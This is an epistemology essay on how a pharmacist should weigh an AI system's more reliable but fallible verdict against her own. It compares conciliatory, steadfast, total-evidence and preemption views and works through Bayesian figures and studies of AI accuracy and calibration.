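# How to respond when an AI system more reliable than you disagrees with you

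## The problem and the terms it needs

When a person reaches one answer to a question and an AI system with a better record reaches another, the person has to decide what to believe and what to do. This is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Before such systems existed, philosophers had worked on two similar problems: how to respond when someone as capable as you disagrees with you, and how far a layperson should follow an expert. The AI case draws on concepts from both debates and adds a source that is usually right but sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

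### The pharmacist and the AI

Suppose a pharmacist checks a prescription for two drugs and concludes that the combination is dangerous. An AI system given the same prescription returns "safe". On yes/no safety questions like this, the pharmacist is right 85% of the time and the AI 95%. Should she dispense the drugs?

The two percentages are each party's share of right answers on a large set of past questions like this one, measured before the disagreement. I assume that the errors are independent, meaning that the pharmacist is wrong equally often on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. I also assume that safe and dangerous combinations are equally common, so the chance of each is one half before anyone looks at the prescription. The AI is right on 95% of the safe combinations and 95% of the dangerous ones, and the pharmacist on 85% of each. Since there are only two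 possible answers, exactly one party is right whenever they disagree. Independence is perhaps the least realistic of these assumptions, because the pharmacist and the AI may have learned from the same reference works, and an error in those works will mislead both.

The AI's higher overall accuracy doesn't establish that it is more reliable on the one prescription in front of the pharmacist. It answers 95% of questions correctly and she answers 85%, so if she had to follow one of the two on every question for the rest of her career, the AI would be the better choice. But 95% is an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of common drug combinations, which make up nine in ten questions, and on only 59% of rare ones. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. If this prescription is a rare combination, and the pharmacist is as accurate on those as on common ones, she is more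 reliable than the AI here, at 85% against 59%.

A model's accuracy on the same question can also change with the documents supplied alongside it. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) put 41 synthetic finance questions to one leading model from each of six laboratories, first with only the relevant documents in the folder and then with many irrelevant ones added. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.2% correct to 67.5%, and the other five lost between 4 and 13 percentage points. The test was small and run by one author at a company, and his audit found that some of the conclusions depend on how the grading software matched answers, but all six models became less accurate.

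The pharmacist may also have reasons that the AI lacks. For example, the patient may have told her about a herbal remedy that isn't in the record. But this doesn't justify going with her own answer whenever she feels sure of it, since she presumably felt sure in many of the 15% of cases she got wrong.

### What current systems get right and wrong

The 95% and 85% figures are stipulated, but one study found similar ones. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave hospital pharmacists in China a closed-book exam on prescription errors and put the same questions to a range of language models. On the 51 questions with a single right answer, the pharmacists averaged from 83.3% in the most junior rank to 90.2% in the most senior. The best model, xAI's Grok 4, scored 94.1%. The margin deserves some caution, because the same model scored 85.7% on a larger set of 1,150 such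 questions, which the pharmacists did not take. The cases also came from training textbooks, and pharmacists at work can look things up.

Results on real patient records are more mixed. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician judged the output. The system agreed with the clinician in 95.7% of cases on whether a patient's medicines called for some intervention. It was fully right in only 46.9% of cases, meaning that it either correctly identified every problem and proposed a suitable remedy, or rightly flagged nothing.

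Some of the errors were false statements within orderly reasoning. The system's output implied in one case that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in a third that it was an opioid. More often, the system misapplied correct facts. One woman had prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, which together made up her intended dose of 3.75 mg. The system flagged a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet.

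The 95.7% is probably too high, because the clinician saw the system's answer before giving a verdict. When Normand and colleagues ran the system repeatedly on the same patients, it often changed its answer. They used the rate of change to estimate that a fresh run would have matched the clinician about 87.8% of the time. Two of the assumptions in the pharmacist's example also don't hold in their results. Patients with a problem outnumbered patients without one, 206 to 71, and the system was more accurate on patients with a problem. It flagged all 206 of them, but it also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71.

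Newer systems still make errors of this sort, at very different rates. The October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across several professional fields, lets a model decline to answer and penalises wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly when it could have declined. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon failed to get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and otherwise declined or answered in part. The test has no human comparison, and its makers removed questions that had become too easy, so the 22% does not show how often a pharmacist would meet an error in ordinary use.

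### Credence, reliability and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, used as a probability in the arithmetic. If the pharmacist's credence that the combination is safe is 0.2, her credence that it is dangerous is 0.8. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on the question, and an epistemic superior is a person or system more likely to be right than you. Both terms refer to your judgement before the disagreement. Otherwise the pharmacist could stop counting the AI, or anyone else, as a superior merely for disagreeing with her.

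Whether one party is more reliable than another depends on the domain and on the method used to answer questions within it. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defines an expert, relative to another person, as someone who is more reliable in a domain when using its proper methods and the relevant input. An astronomer predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson does, but is no better at seeing the comet once it is in the sky. Similarly, an AI could be better than a pharmacist at recalling drug interactions but no better at noticing that a patient looks unwell. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for a system that is reliably better placed than its user to judge questions in some domain, and leaves open whether such a system has beliefs.

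You defer to a source when you adopt its answer because the source gave it. You override the AI when you keep or act on your own answer after seeing that the AI's differs. The pharmacist can also hold off on both and call the prescriber.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

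posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the pharmacist has not yet looked at the prescription and knows only that the AI's answer is "safe". The prior odds that the combination is safe are 1 to 1. The AI returns "safe" for 95% of safe combinations and 5% of dangerous ones, so the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 19 to 1, a credence of 19/20, or 0.95.

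The result equals the AI's accuracy because the starting odds were even. If nine in ten combinations of this type were dangerous, the prior odds would be 1 to 9 and the posterior odds 19 to 9, so the same answer from the same AI would give a credence of about 0.68. The pharmacist's own verdict of "dangerous" is also evidence, and counting it lowers the figure in the original example below 0.95.

### Calibration

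Many AI systems will state a confidence along with an answer if the user asks for one. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A very capable system can still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was about 62%. It settled about 10%, which is far more than most of its users could manage but about a sixth of what its estimates implied. Selecting problems by the model's own high estimates favours the ones it overrates, but a well-calibrated system's estimates would still hold up,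 because events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

Measuring how far calibration differs from accuracy is harder than it may seem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The paper also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weaker because the two models concerned, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A single human volunteer provides better evidence that accuracy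 and calibration can differ, having answered 70.5% of the questions correctly against Gemini's 82.7% but with a nearly identical Brier score of 0.105. One volunteer is very little evidence about people in general, though, and even good calibration across a whole test doesn't establish how far to rely on the confidence stated for one answer.

### Defeaters and the main positions

The pharmacist had reasons for her answer before she saw the AI's verdict, and the main theories differ over what happens to those reasons. A defeater is a reason that takes away the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, and it outweighs the reasons you had. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some of your evidence does not support the conclusion you drew from it.

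Grundmann illustrates undercutting with Fred, who sees widgets that look red and believes they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. This gives Fred no reason to think the widgets are another colour, but under a red light they would look red whatever their colour, so how they look no longer supports his belief. Looking again would not help, however vivid the red. Fred would need a reason from another source, such as someone telling him that the colleague was lying about the light.

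If the AI's "safe" only rebuts the pharmacist's reasons, they still count, and one more good reason might be enough to outweigh the AI's answer. If it undercuts them, they count for nothing on this question, and going over them again with greater conviction doesn't help, just as staring harder at the widgets doesn't help Fred. Grundmann allows that reasons can be partly undercut when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak.

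Theories of disagreement differ on how far she should move towards the AI's answer. On conciliatory views, the disagreement itself should shift her credence, while on steadfast views she may keep her answer if she reasoned well. On the preemption view, a recognised authority's verdict replaces her own reasons on the question. Grundmann defends this view for human experts, treating their verdicts as undercutting defeaters. On the total evidence view, which Lange defends for AI, the verdict is a strong reason that she weighs together with her own. The remaining position treats the AI as a measuring instrument. Its "safe" is then a reading with a known error rate, like the number on a blood-pressure monitor, rather than a second opinion she could disagree with.

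## What theories of disagreement say about peers and superiors

Philosophers developed the conciliatory and steadfast views mainly for disagreements between peers, but the AI in the pharmacist's example is her superior. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own, and he extends this "equal weight view" to superiors and inferiors. Steadfast philosophers who reject the view for peers still concede that you should often defer to someone better placed to judge.

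The two camps define "peer" slightly differently. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, calls two people peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga counts someone as your peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. Elga's definition is easier to apply to an AI because it needs only an estimate of who tends to be right. To use Kelly's, the pharmacist would have to decide whether a language model is thoughtful. She would also have to compare its evidence with hers, when it has processed far more pharmacology but has never met the patient.

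### The conciliatory case

Suppose you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads, as you have done many times. You calculate that each share is $43, and she calculates $45. In past disagreements you have each been right equally often, and neither of you is more tired or has drunk more tonight. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) argues that you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

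You might reply that you have just done the sum and can see that it comes to $43. Christensen's answer, which he gives for two equally good weather forecasters, is to consider what you would have said before either of you had worked anything out. You would have said that, if you disagreed, each of you was equally likely to be wrong. You also knew then that you would end up with a calculation that convinced you, so having one now gives you no reason to change that estimate. He compares the situation to two watches of the same make and record, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. The difference is equally good evidence that your friend's watch is fast and that yours is slow, and it doesn't matter which of them is on your wrist.

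In another of his cases, which is closer to the pharmacist's, two doctors have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One gives the first of two diagnoses a 65% probability and the second 35%, and his colleague reverses the figures. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the evidence supports his colleague's figures just as well as his own and then order the painful treatment because the 65% is his.

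Elga imagines two friends who judge a series of horse races. Each regards the other as an equally good judge, and neither learns the results. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70, and she would conclude that she was the better judge without having checked any results. Elga argues that this would be absurd even if she really were the better judge, since comparing verdicts gave her no evidence of that.

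He concludes that once you learn of a disagreement, your confidence that you are right should equal your prior estimate of your chance of being right in a disagreement of that kind. The estimate is "prior" because it leaves out your reasoning about the disputed question. You don't have to have made it earlier, so the rule also covers a question you settled years before you met the person who disagrees. The estimate should reflect whatever you have learned about the circumstances. If you thought your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, because she can't think straight in the heat, on a hot day you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken.

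The rule allows estimates other than 50%. If you expected the other party to be right in most of your disagreements, you considered them your superior, and under the rule you should favour their answer by the same margin.

### Why the figure is 77% and not 95%

To apply the rule, the pharmacist needs the probability that the AI is right given that the two of them disagree. Take 10,000 questions. The AI answers 9,500 correctly and 500 wrongly. Because the errors are independent, she is wrong on 15% of the 9,500, which makes 1,425 questions that the AI gets right and she gets wrong. She is right on 85% of the 500, which makes 425 questions that she gets right and the AI gets wrong. They disagree on 1,850 questions, or 18.5%, and the AI is right on 1,425 of these:

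P(AI right, given disagreement) = (0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 0.1425 / 0.185 ≈ 0.77

So her credence that the combination is safe should be about 0.77, and her credence that she was right should be about 0.23. The AI's overall accuracy is still 95%, averaged over all the questions. It is right 99% of the time when she agrees with it and 77% of the time when she disagrees.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The AI's verdict of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 19. Her own verdict of "dangerous" has a probability of 0.15 if the combination is safe and 0.85 if it is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 3/17. Multiplying even prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 3.35 to 1 that the combination is safe, or a credence of 0.77. The calculation treats her verdict as evidence with a known error rate and uses it in place of the reasoning behind it.

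If both parties had the same accuracy *a*, the top of the fraction would be *a*(1 − *a*) and the bottom 2*a*(1 − *a*), so the fraction would equal 50% whatever the value of *a*. Two pharmacists who are each right 85% of the time each have an even chance of being right when they disagree. So do two AI systems that are each right 95% of the time, although they disagree less often. However accurate an AI is, it therefore has an advantage in a disagreement only if it is more accurate than the other person.

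How often the AI is right when you disagree depends heavily on how much more accurate it is than you. If errors are independent, the exam scores that Yang and colleagues reported imply that Grok 4 would be right in about 76% of its disagreements with a typical pharmacist of the most junior rank, but in only about 63% of those with one of the most senior rank.

Philosophers sometimes describe conciliation as splitting the difference, which would give the wrong answer here. The AI's verdict alone supports a credence of 0.95 in "safe" and the pharmacist's alone supports 0.15, so the midpoint is 0.55. Splitting the difference does even worse when the two agree. If both said "safe", the midpoint of 0.95 and 0.85 would be 0.90, so her agreement would lower your credence from the 0.95 that the AI's verdict alone supports. Christensen makes the same point in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic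 Self-Criticism*, where someone who is 92% confident learns that a peer, who reached her view in much the same way, is 91% confident. He thinks the first person should become more confident. Giving a peer equal weight means treating her as equally likely to be right, which is different from averaging your credence with hers.

The rule depends on an estimate that the pharmacist may not have. Elga offers no method for rating an advisor, and regards how to do so as a huge question whose answer differs by domain. The 77% is also an average. In the earlier variant of the example, the AI was right on 99% of common combinations and 59% of rare ones. By the same calculation, the AI is about 95% likely to be right when they disagree over a common combination, but only about 20% likely when they disagree over a rare one. If she knows which kind she is looking at, the rule requires her to use the figure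 for that kind. Errors that she and the AI share would push the result above 77%, because they remove disagreements in which she would otherwise have a better chance of being right.

She could avoid some of these problems by keeping a log of her disagreements with the AI and who turned out to be right. The share in which she was right would give her an estimate of the number she needs, without any assumption about independence. She can only keep such a log where someone can eventually find out the answer. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* cites Sarah McGrath's observation that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that moral questions have no such check. Drug safety questions often have one, though for a single patient it may come late or not at all.

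### The independence principle

Elga's requirement to leave out your own reasoning is close to a principle Christensen calls Independence. Under this principle, when you assess how far to trust someone's verdict in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to yours.

Without a principle like this, the pharmacist could argue that because the two drugs are dangerous together and the AI returned "safe", the AI has made a mistake this time, and its good record is no reason to reconsider. But she could argue this way in every disagreement, including the 77% in which she is wrong. Christensen points out that, as a general tactic, this would let a non-expert dismiss even a large number of people he considers experts.

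The principle still leaves her many grounds for doubting the AI. She may discount its answer if she learns that someone typed in the wrong dose or that the model does badly on rare combinations, since either would be a reason for doubt whatever answer she had reached herself. Facts about her own condition count too, such as being at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Elga allows the circumstances to include how much coffee each party has drunk, how confident each was before learning of the disagreement, and how absurd each finds the other's answer. He and Christensen need some such allowance to explain why you may dismiss a friend who calculates a share of the restaurant bill that is larger than the whole bill.

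The circumstances can include only so much detail. If they included every step of the pharmacist's argument, estimating her chance of being right would mean thinking the question through again, and the rule would amount to updating on everything she knows. Looking the pair up in a standard reference is a circumstance, and her past record could show how often she is right after doing so. The fact that the reference lists this pair as unsafe is part of her reasoning about the pair. In practice the distinction will sometimes be harder to make, and a pharmacist who wants to keep her answer has an incentive to make it in her own favour.

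### The steadfast case

Elga describes two consequences that make people resist his equal weight view. If you had to give equal weight to every peer, you would apparently have to suspend judgement on most controversial questions, since your peers are usually divided on them. And if 99 peers had considered a question, your own careful thought would count for a hundredth of the total, so you might as well poll them instead. Elga argues that his view doesn't require such widespread suspension of judgement, but these worries are a large part of the appeal of steadfastness.

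Kelly argues in his early paper that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it less rational to keep your belief. Elga calls this the "right-reasons" view because it makes the answer depend on which of you judged the evidence correctly. If a pharmacist believes "dangerous" on evidence that supports it, she has responded as she should, and a colleague who concluded "safe" from the same evidence has made a mistake. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Kelly asks why she shouldn't treat that mistake as a relevant difference that breaks the apparent symmetry between them.

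Christensen grants that the colleague's answer is evidence that the colleague made a mistake. But it is also evidence that the pharmacist did, so the symmetry remains. The right-reasons view is hard to apply in practice, too, because what she should believe depends on whether she judged the evidence correctly, and the disagreement has put that in doubt. She has judged it correctly in about 23 of every 100 disagreements with the AI, and she may have felt sure in all 100.

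Kelly's early view gives her little support against a superior because he limits it to peers. He thinks it uncontroversial that you should give considerable weight to the view of someone who has more evidence than you, has examined it more carefully, or is more intelligent or less biased, unless you have some compensating advantage. A steadfast philosopher could object that the AI has only a better record, not better evidence about this patient. But the most obvious explanation for a long record of more accurate answers is better information or better use of it.

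David Enoch's *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) defends steadfastness on other grounds. According to Lee's *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, the argument starts from the fact that you rely on your own senses and reasoning to form every belief, including your beliefs about how reliable other people are. You therefore can't treat yourself as just one more gauge of the truth alongside them. A significant part of your evidence about a peer's reliability is how often she has seemed right to you. When she denies something you believe, she seems wrong to you, and that counts against her like any other apparent error. So you should trust yourself more than her unless you have a specific reason to doubt yourself on this occasion, such as being drunk.

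Enoch anticipates the objection that the disagreement counts equally against both parties. He answers that it would if you trusted your peer less because her belief differs from yours, but your reason is that her belief is false. In Lee's example, a friend denies that a chocolate mousse contains a particular chocolate. You trust him less because, as you see it, the mousse does contain that chocolate, not because he disagrees with you.

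Lee replies that even from your own point of view, you can recognise that you make mistakes and that your friend thinks you are making one now. Nearly everyone in a disagreement can recognise both, so he thinks Enoch's argument holds only in rare and unrealistic cases. This seems right for peers with a shared history, and the pharmacist has a further reason not to rely on the argument. It is strongest when you can score someone's answers only by comparing them with your own, but her figure for the AI comes from answers checked some other way. Suppose the AI got 950 out of 1,000 checked questions right. If she counts the present answer as an error purely on her own authority, its record falls from 95% to 94.9%, still well above hers. Her own judgement would affect the score more if she were asking the AI questions that nobody can check.

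### Counting both the evidence and the verdicts

In his early paper, Kelly doubted that a peer's verdict should change your belief if you already have all the evidence behind it, partly because this seemed to count the same evidence twice. He later gave up part of this view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each examines it carefully and declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though she is right, because she is fallible and their verdicts are evidence that she has made a mistake. Evidence about whether you have judged your other evidence correctly is called higher-order evidence. If the colleagues' verdicts together should lower her confidence, then the first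 one should already have lowered it a little.

But Kelly still denies that the verdicts alone determine what you should believe. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You judge it correctly and arrive at 0.2, while your peer misjudges it and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly interprets it, you should both move to 0.5, and the original evidence no longer matters. He thinks the reasonable credence lies between 0.2 and 0.5, because the two verdicts are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, while the evidence still favours 0.2. He also objects that equal weight makes rational belief too easy to acquire. If two peers misread evidence that supports 0.3, and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, they would count as reasonable once they both moved to 0.8. Kelly calls his position the Total Evidence View, and Lange defends a view about AI with the same name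 and central idea.

In one of his arguments, Kelly imagines building a device for forecasting rain. When the device enters a certain state, rain follows 70% of the time, and he and his peers are about as reliable at predicting rain. He would weigh the device's state against his other evidence about the weather, and enough contrary evidence could outweigh it. He sees no reason to treat a peer's opinion differently when it predicts rain equally well. If this is right, the pharmacist can weigh the AI's verdict against her other evidence without first deciding whether the AI has opinions.

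Christensen has two replies to Kelly. First, conciliation is a response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Someone who misreads the original evidence and then compromises correctly can end up with an unreasonable belief, so the original evidence still matters. Second, from your perspective, your verdict and your peer's do not offset each other. Christensen imagines being in a trial of a drug that impairs algebraic reasoning without the person noticing. A 50% chance that he has taken it gives him a strong reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but gives nobody else a reason to doubt theirs. Similarly, your peer's verdict is a check on your reasoning and your own is not. An outsider who studied the evidence and then heard both verdicts might reasonably end up below 0.5, but Christensen thinks you should move to about 0.5.

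On Kelly's later view, the pharmacist's credence in "safe" should depend on whether she has read her evidence correctly. If the evidence strongly supports "dangerous" and she has recognised this, her credence could reasonably be lower than 0.77. If she has misread it, her credence should presumably be higher. Kelly argues that people who judge evidence correctly typically have better grounds for thinking they have done so than people who misjudge it, even when both feel equally sure. This may be true, but it helps the pharmacist only if she can notice the difference, in which case it should show up in her log. For instance, she might find that she won 40% of the disagreements in which she could name a specific interaction and far fewer of the rest. She could then also give herself a higher chance of being right under Elga's rule, so long as having such a reason counts as a circumstance of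 the disagreement. If she can notice nothing that separates the disagreements she wins from the ones she loses, she has no better estimate of that chance than 23%.

The two views also nearly agree when the AI returns only a verdict. Kelly's objections to equal weight concern peers who have told each other what their beliefs rest on. He compares this to opening up two thermometers that disagree to see how each arrived at its reading. When you have no idea how someone reached a view, he thinks it reasonable to treat that view and your own even-handedly until you learn more. The pharmacist is in this position when the AI returns only "safe", with no reasoning to inspect. With a superior, the natural counterpart of even-handedness is to go by the two track records, which gives 77%.

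Elga's rule and Kelly's view differ again when the AI gives its reasons and she finds an apparent error in them, such as the false duplication of ramipril in the study by Normand and colleagues. On Elga's rule, she sets aside the details of both her own reasoning and the AI's. The apparent error counts only as a circumstance of the disagreement, and its weight depends on how often the errors she thinks she has found turn out to be real. On Kelly's view, if the error is real and she recognises it, she already has a reason to give the AI's answer less weight, whether or not she has a record of finding others.

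## The case for letting the AI's verdict replace your own reasons

On the equal weight view, the pharmacist should still give her own verdict some weight. Preemptionists think that once she recognises the AI as an authority on drug combinations, she should set aside her pharmacological reasons and believe the combination is safe because that was the AI's verdict.

### From commands to beliefs

The idea comes from the philosophy of law, where it was about action rather than belief. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz considers two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator hears both sides' reasons and makes a decision, which gives the two people a new reason to act. Raz argues that they shouldn't weigh this reason alongside their original ones. The decision already reflects those reasons, so they would be counting them twice and reopening the dispute they had asked the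 arbitrator to settle. He calls the decision a pre-emptive reason because it replaces the reasons that went into it. On his account, you should normally accept someone's authority in this way when you would act on your reasons more successfully by following that person than by judging for yourself.

Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. If someone is more likely than you to reach the truth on a question, her belief gives you a reason to share it, and this reason replaces the ones you already had. Zagzebski argues that conscientious self-governance requires this. The pharmacist who defers still uses her own judgement when she decides that the AI's record is better than hers. Arnon Keren, whom Lange lists among the defenders of preemption, has also used preemptive reasons to explain what it is to trust someone.

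Lackey objected to Zagzebski that evidence normally adds up, so it isn't obvious how one piece could make another stop counting. Constantin and Grundmann answer in *Epistemic Authority* that the authority's belief is an undercutting defeater, like learning that a red light is shining on widgets that look red, which means their appearance is no longer a good reason to think they are red. Learning what an authority believes gives you a reason to believe it too, and also a reason to think the authority has evaluated your evidence better than you have, so you should no longer rely on that evidence directly.

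### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for preemption is that it leads to more right answers. Of the 10,000 questions in the pharmacist's example, she and the AI are both right on 8,075, only the AI is right on 1,425, and only she is right on 425. If she always defers, she ends up with 8,075 + 1,425 = 9,500 right answers, or 95%. If she always overrides, she ends up with 8,075 + 425 = 8,500, or 85%. If she overrides in a random half of the disagreements, she ends up with about 9,000, or 90%. In general, if she overrides in a random fraction *f* of the disagreements,

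accuracy = 0.95 − 0.10 × *f*

so she does best when *f* is zero.

Raz and Zagzebski both argue, roughly, that you should give your own reasoning no weight when a more reliable authority has given its judgement. As Grundmann explains the argument in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, if you give your own reasoning any weight, it will sometimes outweigh the authority's judgement, and you will be right less often than if you had always deferred.

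Lackey objects that you could follow the authority every time without ignoring your own reasons, by giving its judgement enough weight to always override them. Grundmann replies that this would be ad hoc, because the weight should match how much more trustworthy the authority is. In his example, an authority has a credence of 0.55 in a claim, and a layperson who regards the authority as twice as trustworthy as herself has a credence of 0.1. Weighting their credences accordingly gives (2/3 × 0.55) + (1/3 × 0.1) = 0.4, so she ends up disbelieving a claim that the authority weakly believes.

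In the pharmacist's case, however, if she considers only the two verdicts and weights each by its record, she will always side with the AI, because its likelihood ratio of 19 outweighs hers of 17/3. She therefore scores 95%, the same as she would by ignoring her own verdict.

Grundmann's example also doesn't show that the layperson is wrong to weigh the authority's view against her own. A well-calibrated authority with a credence of 0.55 is wrong about 45% of such claims. If the layperson is well calibrated too, only one in ten of the claims to which she gives 0.1 is true. With even prior odds and independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the authority's odds of 11 to 9 by her odds of 1 to 9, which gives a credence of about 0.12. She should therefore reject the claim, and more firmly than the average of 0.4 suggests. She should follow the authority only if her own credence is badly calibrated,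 or if the authority has already considered whatever makes her so confident.

Lackey also proposes deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong, which she thinks would work better than always deferring. Grundmann doubts that it would, though he accepts that the question is empirical. He cites the psychologist David Dunning's work on how people who know little about a subject are often confident for bad reasons, such as that an answer came to them easily or fits what they already believed. Moldovan (2025), in *The limits of autonomous critical thinking*, notes that earlier writers have also doubted how reliably non-experts assess technical evidence without relying on experts. But the pharmacist isn't a non-expert, and she has the AI's verdict as well as her own reasoning.

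An exception improves the pharmacist's record if she is right in more than half of the disagreements it covers. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 questions concern drugs she dispenses every day, and that she is right on 98% of these while the AI is right on 95%. She would be right and the AI wrong on 98 of them, and the reverse would be true on 38. If she overrode the AI in these 136 disagreements and deferred in all the others, she would get 9,560 of the 10,000 questions right, or 95.6%. If she instead overrode it in 136 disagreements because she felt sure, and was right in 40% of them, she would get about 9,473 right, or 94.7%.

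A preemptionist could reply that the AI isn't the pharmacist's superior on drugs she dispenses every day, so it has no authority there and she may use her own judgement. This seems correct, but it means that preemption permits the same overrides as a sensible policy of weighing. The dispute is then about how finely to divide up the questions. The track-record argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than preemptionists draw from it, which is that overriding the AI without skill leads to more errors. The pharmacist may still use her own reasons, because the argument gives no grounds for thinking her overrides would be as arbitrary as a coin toss.

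### Reasons the expert has already weighed

To get from "weigh carefully" to "ignore", a preemptionist needs to explain why even careful weighing would go wrong. Grundmann tries to do this in *Preemptive Authority*. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns from her teacher that Einstein rejected the idea that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had the same everyday experience, along with much other evidence, and he was far better at reasoning about physics. Grundmann's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

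1. If a layperson weighs evidence that the expert has already considered on top of the expert's judgement, her judgement will differ from the expert's.
2. If her judgement differs from the expert's in these circumstances, it is most likely irrational.
3. So if she weighs that evidence on top of the expert's judgement, her judgement will most likely be irrational.

The first premise is most plausible for credences. If Sara gives her everyday experience even a little weight, her credence will differ slightly from Einstein's. The second premise holds because the expert's judgement is probably the rational response to all the evidence, including hers. If she moves away from it, she has probably counted some evidence twice, relied on something the expert knows to be irrelevant, or weighed the evidence wrongly.

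Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on grounds outside the domain, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. The pharmacist could have reason to believe any of these. If the patient has told her about a herbal remedy that isn't in the record, that fact still counts as evidence. If the AI returned "safe" partly because the alternative drug is expensive, it relied on something outside its expertise in pharmacology. And if the guidelines leave open how much extra bleeding risk makes a combination "dangerous", two competent people could read the same evidence and answer differently.

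In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann gives a longer version of the argument, with the example of Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Someone asks for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, and Bryan answers 198,451 within seconds. If you do the sum yourself and get the same result, Grundmann thinks your calculation makes no difference. If you get a different result, you have probably made a mistake. In either case, you shouldn't use your own calculation to decide what the sum is.

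This argument is persuasive about which answer to accept but not about how confident to be in it. If the pharmacist ignored her own verdict, her credence in the AI's answer would always be 0.95, when it should be 0.99 if she agrees and 0.77 if she doesn't. Her confidence would be correct on average but too high whenever they disagreed.

Her verdict carries this information only if the AI sometimes makes mistakes that she doesn't. If the AI errs by relying on a faulty reference work that she also used, her agreement adds no evidence that the AI is right. If it errs by misusing good evidence, she may well have used the same evidence correctly. Grundmann's premises describe an expert who has considered all the evidence and responded to it rationally, and who would therefore rarely make the second kind of mistake. These premises fit Einstein better than a language model that sometimes misreads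 a prescription.

Grundmann accepts that the verdicts of less reliable people can count against an expert. He imagines 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time and who independently reach the same result. Their agreement would outweigh the verdict of an expert who is right 90% of the time. He classes this agreement as social evidence, which an expert's judgement does not preempt. It seems the pharmacist could count her own verdict in the same way, as one vote from someone who is right 85% of the time. She would then arrive at 0.77 without reconsidering any pharmacology. Grundmann would probably object, since he thinks she should leave her own judgement out.

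He also assumes that if you have good reason to think it would be irrational to use some evidence, it is irrational to use it. He acknowledges that the philosophers Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson reject this, and he doesn't defend it at length. To motivate it, he imagines that you have a perfect mathematical proof and then learn that you have breathed a gas which makes invalid proofs seem valid. He thinks you are no longer justified in believing the result. Most people would probably agree, but the gas gives you reason to distrust your sense that any proof is valid, whereas the pharmacist has learned only that there is a 77% chance she was wrong about one prescription. That is a good reason to doubt her answer, but a weaker reason to disregard everything that led her to it.

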